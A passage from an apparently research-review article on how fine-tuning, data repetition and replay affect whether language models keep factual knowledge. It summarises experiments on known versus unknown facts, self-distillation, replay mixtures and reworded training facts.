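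The Wikipedia result is particularly relevant to factual knowledge. When Li and colleagues kept the total amount of Wikipedia text constant but used fewer distinct pages, the loss on unseen pages rose sharply beyond two passes. Four passes over mathematics text did little harm. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to noise, the unpredictable part of a text, which a model starts to memorise once it has learned the rest. The difference probably also arises because rereading one encyclopedia article does not teach a model the facts in another, whereas mathematical methods carry over between problems. The number of passes had little effect on the loss for scientific papers and news, so the damage was mostly confined to the kind of text that was repeated.

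Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, did find that repetition made models worse at predicting general text, but they repeated data far more. A tenth of their training tokens came from a small set of web documents repeated up to thousands of times, and the rest were fresh. Loss on unseen web text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. For a model with 344 million weights, that number was about 155, and the model did no better than one trained without repetition using two thirds of the computing power.

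The most harmful number of repeats fell as models grew, roughly as 2.31 × 10¹⁰ / N^0.96 for a model with N weights. This gives about 53 repeats for a model with 1 billion weights, though Chudnovsky and colleagues trained no model that large. In the specialised pre-training experiments, a 10% share over 200 billion tokens meant about 67 passes, so the fact that the general loss got worse there is not surprising. A smaller share means fewer repeats and displaces less general text.

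### Timing without repetition

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, pre-trained models on 128 billion tokens and began mixing in code at different points, from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens, while avoiding repeated data. The code made up 10% to 80% of the text from then on. After fine-tuning on Python, the models that had started early with 80% code had the lowest loss on code. Among those that started at 105 billion tokens, 80% worked much worse than 10%, so using more code did not make up for starting late.

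The effect on loss for general text depended on which data was added. A model with 1 billion weights had a loss of 3.134 on C4 web text after ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning on school maths problems. Mixing other mathematical text into the later part of pre-training reduced this loss to 3.018, while mixing in code raised it to 3.158.

### Skills and facts

Feng and colleagues mainly measured how well a model retained a skill it learned after general pre-training, such as predicting music text. This differs from retaining facts from the general corpus, such as which country Milan is in. The C4 and Dolma results suggest that early exposure also protects general knowledge, but they are average losses, which don't test whether the model remembers particular facts.

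*Physics of Language Models* (2023) tested factual knowledge directly, using invented people. The pre-training data included biographies of everyone but questions and answers about only half of them, and the test asked about the other half. A larger share of questions in the mixture raised accuracy, especially when the biographies had less variety in wording. Early exposure to the question format therefore helped the models use facts that they had seen only in biographies.

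*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) compares two ways of training models on facts about 10,000 invented people. One group of models trained on biographies first and then on questions, and the other trained on both together. The paper concludes that training on biographies first encourages rote memorisation, while mixing in the questions teaches knowledge the model can use. Both papers study whether a model can produce a fact when asked, which is different from whether it keeps the fact after later training on something else.

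## Fine-tuning on facts the model knows and facts it does not

To study factual overlap, researchers grade facts by how well a model knows them, fine-tune the model on a chosen mixture of those facts, and then question it again. This lets them measure directly whether the model still knows the facts it knew before, which was not possible in most of the replay experiments.

Suppose a model knows where Milan and Turin are, and a trainer fine-tunes it on the locations of Milan and a hamlet it does not know. Training on Milan's location may protect the model's answer about Milan and may also help protect its answer about Turin, which is not in the fine-tuning data. Learning about the hamlet may damage the answer about Turin. An average test score can combine all three effects, so a better score after adding known facts does not show which effect is responsible.

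### Degrees of knowledge

SliCK, the grading method of Gekhman and colleagues, has two grades between HighlyKnown (always right) and Unknown (never right). A fact is MaybeKnown if the model's most likely answer is right in some of the ten rounds of questioning but not all. For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model sometimes answered Punta Gorda, which is correct, and sometimes Belmopan. A fact is WeaklyKnown if the most likely answer is never right but at least one randomly sampled answer is. In the source dataset, 23% of the facts were MaybeKnown and 17% were WeaklyKnown.

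The grades are fairly reliable. After fine-tuning on other facts, no model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, so the models knew few of these facts. Using fewer than ten rounds made the Unknown grade less reliable. Grading took a lot of computation, with 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the whole dataset. The grades also apply only to the model that gave the answers, so many facts in a dataset may be known to one model but unknown to another.

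### Damage from unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions, varying the share that was Unknown. The questions covered 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is or who someone married. No subject or answer appeared in both the training and test sets, so the model could answer test questions only from what it already knew. The researchers tested each model when it scored highest on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes over the data, and again after 50 passes, when it had memorised every training example.

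Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown examples grew. But a larger Unknown share also meant fewer known examples, so the researchers repeated the runs with the Unknown examples removed and not replaced. At the best stopping point, this made almost no difference to accuracy. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones, which take longer to learn. After 50 passes through the data, removing the Unknown examples clearly improved accuracy, and the improvement was greater when there had been more of them. Unknown examples therefore reduced accuracy only once the model had learned them.

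A simple equation summarises the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

k is the number of known training facts the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same fraction for Unknown facts. The equation explains 86% of the variation between runs and between passes. For seven kinds of fact absent from the training data, the coefficients were smaller, at 3.2 and −3.0, but had the same signs. A model that learns the location of an unfamiliar place can therefore become worse at naming a company's founder.

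The researchers also trained models on one grade at a time. The table gives their percentage accuracy on all test questions and on the HighlyKnown ones alone.

| Training facts | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown, best point | HighlyKnown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
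| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

Training on Unknown facts alone eventually made the model lose over 40% of its best-known answers. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave a higher overall score than training only on the best-known facts, mainly because accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions was 69.9% instead of 60.1%.

Kaplan and colleagues found a similar loss in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. When they fine-tuned it only on HighlyKnown facts, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones fell from about 16% to below 5%. They suggest that such training favours a way of retrieving facts that suits firmly stored ones and makes weakly stored ones harder to retrieve. Restating known facts can therefore harm a model's other knowledge, though this model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts was already low.

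Their main experiment isolates the damage to firmly held facts. They trained the model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts of the same four kinds. Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once the model had learned them. When the Unknown facts were left out of training, accuracy ended at 95.8%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, ended 11 to 12 points lower with the Unknown facts than without them. In all three models, accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones. In the smallest, it dropped from about 64% to 43% on MaybeKnown facts.

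### Restated facts survive

The same experiment gives strong evidence that restating a fact during fine-tuning helps the model keep it. At the end of training on the mixture, the model correctly answered 99.0% of the HighlyKnown questions in its training data and 78.0% of the held-out ones. Both sets covered the same kinds of fact, so the 21-point gap comes almost entirely from training on the individual questions.

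*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* reports a similar result with far fewer facts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match 400 Gene Ontology terms with their codes, such as "mitochondrion" with GO:0005739, and withheld another 400 pairs. Before fine-tuning, the model got 22 of the training pairs and 21 of the withheld pairs right. Over 20 passes through the training pairs, it got 24 of these 43 wrong at least once.

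The earlier estimate that the model lost trained pairs at a tenth of the rate of withheld pairs adjusts for how well the model knew each pair and how common the pair was in the literature. Because there were so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3% to 32% of the rate for withheld pairs. A pair also counts as lost after its first wrong answer, even if the model later recovers, and the estimate averages over an effect that changed during training.

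In this experiment, only 22 of the 400 training examples were known pairs, and any protection they gave the withheld pairs was too weak to prevent rapid losses. Neither how well the model knew a pair beforehand nor how often its code appeared in the literature reliably predicted whether the model would retain it. With only 43 pairs, though, the researchers could have missed a small or moderate effect.

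### Facts the model has seen but barely learned

A fact can be in the pre-training corpus and still be nearly unknown to the model. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) pre-trained a small model on artificial facts, some of which appeared far more often than others. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about either the most common facts or the rarest ones. Although the model could recall all of these facts in their original format, fine-tuning on the common ones gave about 10% better accuracy on other questions than fine-tuning on the rare ones. The gap narrowed with longer pre-training, when even rare facts had appeared many times.

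They explain this with a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer uses attention to set how much each word in the text contributes to the next prediction. In the question "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", the name contributes what the model has stored about this person, while the word "occupation" makes any common job a more likely answer.

During fine-tuning, the model compares how much each part helps to predict the correct answer. The relevance of the name is

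the name's score for the correct answer − its average score over the answers the model currently favours,

and the relevance of the question wording has the same form. The shift of attention towards the name is proportional to the first relevance minus the second. For example, suppose that "Edwin Wallock" has a relevance of 1 for "actor" and the word "occupation" has a relevance of 3, because many people in the corpus are actors. Training then moves attention away from the name. If a well-known actor's name has a relevance of 5, training moves attention towards it.

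The same adjustment affects other facts because it applies to every question about occupations. After fine-tuning on enough obscure actors, the model may largely ignore the name and call a botanist an actor. In the simplified transformer, the model gets a fact wrong when its attention to the name drops below a threshold that is inversely proportional to how strongly the name is linked to the right answer. It therefore gets weakly stored facts wrong first, even though its stored links have not changed.

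To test this in real models, Ghosal and colleagues made two fine-tuning sets with identical answers. The answer was USA for every country question, soccer for every sport question, and actor for every occupation question. One set asked about well-known subjects, such as the actor Vanessa Angel, and the other about obscure ones, such as Wallock. The test questions all had different answers, so a model could not answer them correctly by repeating the three from fine-tuning.

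Accuracy was 20.1% before fine-tuning, 44.5% after training on the well-known subjects, and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. Even the obscure set therefore improved accuracy overall, presumably by teaching the format. Llama-7B's attention to the subject's name was also lower after training on the obscure set, as the theory predicts. The two sets led to about the same accuracy on the most popular fifth of test subjects, and the gap appeared on less popular ones.

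Both fine-tuning sets probably restated facts from the pre-training corpus, yet they had different effects on the model's knowledge of other facts. Checking only whether a fact appears in the corpus would not distinguish the two sets.

Ghosal and colleagues' advice to train on well-known facts is probably compatible with the good results from MaybeKnown examples. They split facts into halves by popularity, so their better-known half probably contained many facts that SliCK would grade as MaybeKnown. Together, the results suggest leaving out facts the model barely knows without restricting the data to facts it never gets wrong.

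### Why similar names cause more damage

Kaplan and colleagues found that learning some unknown facts does much more damage than learning others. They taught Qwen the countries of invented places, using between a thousand and a million places and the same question wording throughout. With a million places, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points when the names were city-like, such as "Bergadena", but by about 4 when they were random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. If learning any unknown fact taught a model to ignore names or make up answers, both kinds of name would have led to similar damage.

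They also made labels of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters. With 10,000 new facts of each type, forgetting rose steadily with the average similarity to real cities:

| New labels | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
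| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Replacing the real country names in the answers with invented or random ones hardly changed the damage, so the damage depended on how similar the subjects were.

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links each subject to an answer. One training step on Bergadena changes Milan's score for any answer by

learning rate × (effect on that answer) × (overlap between Bergadena and Milan).

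This resembles the formula that Ramasesh and colleagues used for image classifiers, in which forgetting requires both overlap and an error to correct. If the model already knows where a city is, there is almost no error, so training on that city hardly changes its answers about other cities. Training is therefore harmful when it teaches a new fact about a familiar-looking subject.

The theory predicts that forgetting caused by many new facts depends on their number multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. The measured similarities do not fit this prediction if they are used as the overlap. A million random labels with a similarity of 0.45 give a product of at least 200,000, while 10,000 city-like names can give at most 10,000, yet the random labels caused less forgetting. For random labels, the measured similarity is probably much higher than the relevant overlap, perhaps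 because all the model's representations have something in common. Kaplan and colleagues present the theory as a guide to the order of effects, not their size.

The experiment covered only one kind of fact, and every random label began with "Loc_", which may have made it easy for the model to keep the labels separate from cities. Still, it is hard to explain the result as a general habit of guessing, because the question wording and the training method were the same throughout.

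### Do known examples protect other facts?

Adding known examples to a dataset of fixed size reduces the number of unknown ones. A model may then forget less only because it has fewer unknown examples to learn, in which case replacing them with any harmless filler would have the same effect. Known examples protect other facts only if adding them reduces forgetting when the number of unknown examples stays the same.

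Gekhman and colleagues' results can be used to roughly check whether the known facts in a mixture protect against forgetting. After 50 passes, the model trained only on Unknown facts had lost about 40 points on HighlyKnown questions since its best point. The natural mixture was about 36% Unknown, so if the loss were proportional to the number of Unknown facts, the model trained on it should have lost about 14 points. It lost only 2.5. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, a hundred times as many city-like names caused less than four times as much forgetting. This counts against the possibility that forgetting grows faster than the number of unknown facts, which would explain the gap without any protection.

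An experiment by Ghosal and colleagues suggests the same. They fine-tuned models on the most popular half, the least popular half, or a random half of several sets of questions. Models trained on a random half did only slightly worse than those trained on the most popular half. A random half has about as many popular facts as unpopular ones, so these models should have scored roughly midway between the other two if popular facts helped only by taking the place of unpopular ones. The result fits their theory, in which training on a well-known subject moves attention back towards names for every question of that kind.

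The most direct test is in Dang, Hu and colleagues' *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). They invented people with four attributes: birth year, death year, university and main subject of study. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about some of these people through further pre-training, which made those facts known. Then they fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes, replacing some of the known facts about one attribute with unknown ones.

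In one version, they kept the remaining known facts about that attribute in the training data. In the other, they removed those facts, so every example about, say, universities was new to the model. Both versions had the same number of unknown facts. With the known facts kept, accuracy on other known facts fell slowly at first and dropped sharply only when unknown facts dominated. With them removed, accuracy fell steeply even when there were few unknown facts.

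Removing the known facts also gave the model less practice at that kind of question, which might explain part of the drop. But accuracy also fell faster on a separate set of real-world questions, where a lack of practice on one invented attribute is a less likely cause. Repeating the experiment with real facts gave consistent results.

The protection seems to depend on the known examples covering the same type of fact. When all the questions about one attribute, such as university, were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half on average, even though known examples about the other three attributes remained in the mixture. Dang and colleagues also found that attention to people's names declined as the share of unknown facts rose. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored this attention and reduced the errors. This supports Ghosal and colleagues' account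 and suggests that a small amount of repetition can help if it comes late.

Kaplan and colleagues' results show that such protection has limits. They trained on one HighlyKnown fact for every Unknown one, all drawn from the same four kinds of fact, and the smallest model still lost 15 points. They did not report a run on the same Unknown facts alone, so the loss might have been larger without the known ones.

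### Adding known facts to a LoRA adapter

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between 1 and 3,000 unknown facts using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. For each new fact, they included no extra examples, one or ten HighlyKnown facts, or one or ten rewordings of the question about that fact. They then graded the model again on all 21,036 questions in their dataset. The table shows the percentage of questions on which its grade got worse.

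| New facts | No extra examples | One known fact each | Ten known facts each | Ten rewordings each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 24.5 | 18.1 | 15.8 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 14.8 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 17.4 |
| 100 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| 500 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 21.3 | 25.0 |
| 3,000 | 23.5 | 20.2 | 14.9 | 25.3 |

Pletenev and colleagues conclude that mixing in known facts works best. Adding one known fact per new fact reduced the losses at every size except the smallest, but usually by a few points at most. Adding ten per new fact increased the losses in four of the six cases. The low figure of 14.9% in the last row is misleading, because that model may have forgotten less only because it learned just 48% of the new facts, compared with 98% when there were no extra examples.

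Even the modest benefit of adding one known fact per new fact may come, at least in part, from the model retaining the known facts it practised in training rather than from protection of other facts. The final test included practised facts, and the scores do not separate them from the rest. With 500 new facts, for example, up to 500 of the 2,732 HighlyKnown questions could have been in the training data. The number of passes was also fixed at ten, so adding ten examples per new fact meant processing eleven times as many training examples.

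The loss with ten new facts was unusually large because the model began giving the same few answers to many questions. It named the French town of Alençon 9,393 times. The number of different answers it gave fell from about 48,000 to 23,000, and adding ten known facts for each new one raised that number to about 37,000. In this case, the known facts seem to have helped by making the training data less lopsided.

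Fine-tuning also made the model less likely to decline a question. It declined about 15% of the questions before training and almost none after training on ten or more new facts. Some apparent gains in knowledge were answers the model could already have given but had declined to. When the model was trained on 3,000 new facts, questions about those facts made up 14% of the test, which accounts for much of the 22% of questions whose grade improved.

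Scores on other tests don't clearly support adding either kind of example. Adding ten known facts or ten rewordings per new fact lowered accuracy on MMLU's exam questions. Rewordings did better than the alternatives on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, even though they increased the losses in the researchers' own dataset at most sizes.

### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, since models usually fit examples containing known facts before those containing unknown ones. This works if the aim is to teach a format or a task, but it leaves most of the new facts unlearned. It is also harder to apply when a model is learning several tasks with different best stopping points.

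Another option is to keep the unknown questions but change their answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced these answers with "I don't know" in a mixture that was half Unknown. The model then correctly answered 61.8% of the questions it chose to answer, both at the best stopping point and after 50 passes. With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. However, the model trained on the changed answers attempted only 58.7% of the questions at the best stopping point and 55.6% after 50 passes, so it got about 36% and then 34% of all questions right, fewer than the model trained on the original answers. It made fewer mistakes but also withheld some answers that it would have got right.

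If the model has to learn new facts, self-distillation does much better than early stopping. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts to teach it the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full mixture, penalizing any shift in its next-token probabilities away from the copy's. The table compares this with other methods on the same 16,000 facts.

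| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty on large weights | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on changing weights that matter for known facts | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Self-distillation needed no extra examples of old facts. It worked just as well when the penalty covered only the 76 tokens to which the copy gave the highest probability, but not when it covered 76 random ones. Self-distillation seems to help by keeping the balance between plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece for the country a city is in, rather than just by limiting how far the weights move.

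Training only the attention layers and freezing the rest protected old facts because the model hardly learned any new ones. In the larger models, protecting old facts required training just one part of each attention layer. In tests that trained other parts of the smallest model, the more new facts it learned, the more old ones it generally lost. Freezing weights is therefore useful for teaching a format but not for adding knowledge.

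Both methods also helped when the model trained on Alpaca's instructions, where facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on held-out facts ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training, compared with 79.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. The difference between the two methods is about two of the 229 test questions, which is too small to matter. Attention-only training produced slightly less preferred responses.

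A trainer can instead remove unknown facts from the data, although this is harder when they are spread through long answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in an instruction dataset into separate claims. For each claim, they wrote five questions and had the pre-trained model, Qwen3-4B, answer each one twice. If the model could not recall a claim consistently, they rewrote the answer without that claim. About 79% of the claims that depended on factual knowledge passed the test.

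When the model fine-tuned with filtering was asked for biographies of 500 people, Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it refused 252 of the requests, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinarily fine-tuned model had made things up. Becker and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model's statements, not how many facts it had retained since pre-training, so their results support filtering more as a way to reduce false claims than as a way to prevent forgetting.

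## Experiments with invented facts, repeated or reworded

Researchers who invent facts can decide how often each one appears in the pre-training corpus and how it is worded, which nobody knows exactly for real facts. They also know for certain which facts are new to the model, and after fine-tuning they can test it on every invented fact from pre-training.

### A collapse in the first few hundred steps

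In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues invented 64,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They generated biographies from templates and trained a small eight-layer model on them. For each person they reserved some templates for testing, so the model could not succeed by reciting a memorised sentence.

They then fine-tuned the model on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it predicted the original people's attributes almost as badly as a model with no information about any individual, although it still got some of them right. By then it had learned very little about the new people. Its predictions about the original people worsened more when there were more new people. Learning was slow partly because the model at first made confident wrong predictions about the new people, which training had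 to undo.

When Zucchet and colleagues mixed in biographies of the original people, the model regained part of what it had lost and ended with better recall than without replay. The paper is inconsistent about whether replay also reduced the initial drop in recall.

Fine-tuning a model only on people from its pre-training data caused no such collapse. In pre-training, 8,000 of the 128,000 people had appeared eight times as often as the others. After pre-training, the model was accurate on these 8,000 but got only about half of the attributes right for the remaining 120,000. Fine-tuning on the 120,000 raised that to nearly 70%. All the facts in the fine-tuning data had appeared in pre-training, but the biographies were newly generated, so the wording was not repeated.

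Zucchet and colleagues attribute the collapse to changes in the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers and store the links between names and attributes. They mostly rule out a drop in attention to names, like the one Ghosal and colleagues observed, because the model's attention patterns hardly changed. A small network with no attention, trained to link 8,192 random keys to values, also showed much the same collapse and partial repair. The two groups' results may differ because Zucchet and colleagues made all the values of an attribute equally common, so ignoring the name would have done little to improve the model's predictions.

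*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, a follow-up that Zucchet co-wrote, links the collapse to which answers the new facts use. The researchers split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. They pre-trained a model on people in group A, whose answers came from one half, and group B, whose answers came from the other. Then they fine-tuned it only on new people. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of B stayed mostly intact at first, but recall of A collapsed. Recall of A partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, without further training on anyone from A, and then declined slowly.

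The paper attributes this to two processes. When all the new answers lie in one half, every training example pushes the model towards that half. The names appear in similar sentences, so the push also shifts the model's representations of the old facts, and A's answers become less likely. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, so training reverses it. The slow decline comes from smaller changes to individual facts, which accumulate and do not reverse.

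The researchers found the same sequence for real facts in OLMo 2 1B when they fine-tuned the model on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. When the new facts concerned real products, whose manufacturer can be partly guessed from the product type, recall of the old facts never recovered during training. A larger gap between old and new answers therefore did not protect the old facts, and in the controlled model it made the initial damage to group A more sudden. This account may not fully explain the original collapse, though, because the new people in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment seem to have had the same range of answers as the old ones, which should have led to a gradual decline.

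### Protection for facts outside the replay data

Many replay experiments do not show whether replay protects facts missing from the replayed text. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to check. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 facts until it got nearly all of them right. In one version, the facts were pairs of random strings, such as the key e6395973 and the value 8219acf2. In two others, they were trivia questions from the PopQA and TriviaQA datasets that the model could not answer beforehand.

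They then trained the model on 2,000 examples of something else. They continued until it had almost memorised these examples, to provoke as much forgetting as possible. In some runs they also replayed a small share of the original facts. The table gives accuracy on all 2,000 original facts after this training, averaged over five datasets of chat, maths or code and three datasets of other facts.

| Original facts | Later training | No replay | 1% replayed | 10% replayed |
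|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Chat, maths or code | 40.1% | 73.9% | 83.9% |
| Random strings | Other facts | 17.9% | 35.0% | 41.6% |
| PopQA | Chat, maths or code | 64.9% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| PopQA | Other facts | 52.9% | 51.1% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA | Chat, maths or code | 71.4% | 81.8% | 94.4% |
| TriviaQA | Other facts | 44.3% | 43.8% | 57.8% |

Here 10% means 200 of the 2,000 original facts, so the replayed facts can contribute at most 10 points to the score. In the first row, the model must have recalled at least 82% of the random strings that the researchers did not replay, compared with about 40% without replay. Replaying only 20 strings raised the score by 34 points. Because the strings are random, replaying some cannot have retaught the model the others. Chen and colleagues infer that the others were still stored in the weights and that the model had trouble retrieving them.

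Replay worked much less well when the later training also consisted of facts, and 1% replay did nothing for the two trivia sets. This may be because chat or code mainly changes how the model responds to a question, which replaying a few old questions can correct, while new facts also interfere with the stored answers. Chen and colleagues had expected replay to be weak for isolated facts, since a few of them carry little information about the rest. That explanation is less likely, because replay worked well for equally isolated facts when the later training was chat, maths or code.

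The averages are safer to rely on than the figure for any single pair of datasets, because the individual figures vary a lot. For example, after training on GSM8K's maths problems without replay, accuracy on the TriviaQA facts was 9.4% in the paper's main results and 57.6% in its replay comparison.

Replay still helps the facts it includes more than those it leaves out. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then trained them on 20,000 others. The models kept a substantial amount of the old knowledge when replay made up only 10% of the later data. With the same amount of replay, they forgot noticeably less when it included one biography of each of the original people than when it included two biographies of half of them. This suggests that replay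 does more than keep the weights near their old values, since in that case the choice of people should have mattered little.

Their theory gives a reason. In a simplified one-layer model, old and new facts share word pieces such as a first name. If training continues long enough, the model's prediction from each shared piece settles at

(1 − α) × the old answers linked to it + α × the new answers linked to it,

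where α is the share of new data. Without replay α is 1, so the old answers disappear no matter how well the model knew them. A penalty on changing important weights alters how fast this happens but hardly changes the end point. In their experiments, such a penalty did slow forgetting at first but left the final recall of old facts unchanged. Fine-tuning runs that stop early never reach the end point, so a penalty may be more useful in practice than the theory implies.

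Wang and colleagues also had the original model write the replay text, and the results depended heavily on the prompt. When replay made up 20% of the data, a 160-million-weight model gave the complete correct answer for 1.2% of old attributes if the replay text was generated from random snippets of the new biographies, 5.8% if it was generated from a special token, and 25.2% if it was generated from the snippets to which the model paid most attention. These results suggest that self-generated text has to mention particular people to preserve facts about them, even though Marek and colleagues found that such text can keep the pre-training loss low.

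### Unrelated text

Chen and colleagues got better results in some cases by adding text unrelated to the facts. They call the method REMIX, for random and generic data mixing. The random text is sequences of 50 dictionary words that the model has to memorise, and the generic text comes from Knowledge Pile, a general corpus. They added two such passages for every ordinary example, either while the model was learning the original facts or during the later training.

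The next table shows accuracy on the original facts after later training on other facts, for the same three datasets as the replay results.

| Text added | Random strings | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Random words, while learning the original facts | 35.5% | 50.9% | 46.3% |
| General text, while learning the original facts | 11.1% | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Random words, in later training | 2.8% | 29.7% | 21.4% |
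| General text, in later training | 36.8% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Random words first, general text later | 67.4% | 85.7% | 88.4% |
| 10% of the original facts, in later training | 41.6% | 64.8% | 57.8% |

Adding general text to the later training preserved the trivia facts much better than replaying 10% of them did. However, this test compared 4,000 general passages with 200 replayed facts, and Chen and colleagues did not test equal numbers. When the later training was chat, maths or code, 10% replay did better than REMIX on all three sets of facts. Mistral-7B forgot far fewer of the trivia facts to begin with, and REMIX slightly lowered its accuracy on those from TriviaQA, from 83.2% to 80.5%.

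General text of this sort helped the model keep the facts in the test, even though it contained almost none of them. Bethune and colleagues and others use the same kind of text as replay, so this result is evidence in favour of replaying pre-training text, at least when the new data consists of facts.

Chen and colleagues explain the benefit with gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. After one small step on new data,

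rise in loss on the old facts ≈ −learning rate × (old gradient · new gradient).

The loss on the old facts rises when the gradient on the new data opposes the gradient on the old facts. Adding other text to the later training helps if it makes the combined gradient less opposed to the old facts' gradient. General text may do this because it resembles the old questions more than the new data does, and it also keeps the model from overfitting a narrow dataset. Random words help only in the first stage, where they seem to change how the model stores the facts. In models trained with REMIX, the correct answer to a TriviaQA question first appeared in layer 22.6 on average, compared with layer 24.2 in models trained without REMIX.

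This is more an intuition than a derivation. The model had learned the old facts almost perfectly, so their gradient was close to zero, and the formula would predict hardly any forgetting. The researchers use the gradients to represent the overall direction of training and leave out the higher-order terms, which would have to account for most of the forgetting. The shift to earlier layers is also only a correlation.

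### The same sentence or many wordings

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, provide the strongest case for less repetition, though it concerns repetition within the new data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on invented facts one at a time, starting each round from the model produced by the previous one. One fact was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. In the drilled version, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. In the varied version, it trained on 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, practical consequences and contrasts with common knowledge.

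After training on 20 repeated facts, the model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first 19. When the facts were reworded instead, it correctly answered 46%. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% for repetition and 36.8% for rewording.

The researchers then checked whether training on the original fact or on the later facts was responsible. For each of 24 original facts, they taught the model that fact and then ten others. The table shows the model's final accuracy on questions about the original fact.

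| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts drilled | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Rewording the later facts raised retention by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3), while rewording the original fact made no clear difference. Repeating a fact in the same words therefore harmed retention of other facts. In the 20-fact sequence, 69% of the wrong answers about completely forgotten facts contained material from a later fact.

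Wording alone may not explain the difference. Training on one sentence moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. The varied examples also gave the model continued practice at answering questions. Varied prompts were not enough by themselves, since retention was only 13% to 31% when the model used the same prompts to learn from predictions it had made while shown the fact.

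O'Neill and colleagues also tried to make successive updates point in more separate directions, which might help, according to theories of interference. This reduced the measured overlap between updates by more than half, but the overlap was already tiny. Accuracy on the harder questions about old facts was 46.7% with the change and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to show a benefit.

Even with varied training, the model's average score on a mixture of exam questions, maths problems and formatting tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after 20 facts. The tracked facts were invented and recently taught, and most contradicted what the model had learned in pre-training. They may be easier to lose than a fact like Milan's location, which the model has been trained on many times in different words.

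Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how quickly a model forgets the repeated fact itself. They resumed the pre-training of OLMo models and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either in the same words or reworded each time. The rest of the data was ordinary pre-training text.

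Identical passages raised the probability of the correct answers more, even in test sentences with different wording. But this gain faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had reached about the same level. The share of the gain that a model loses between step t₁ and step t₂ is roughly

a × log(t₂ / t₁),

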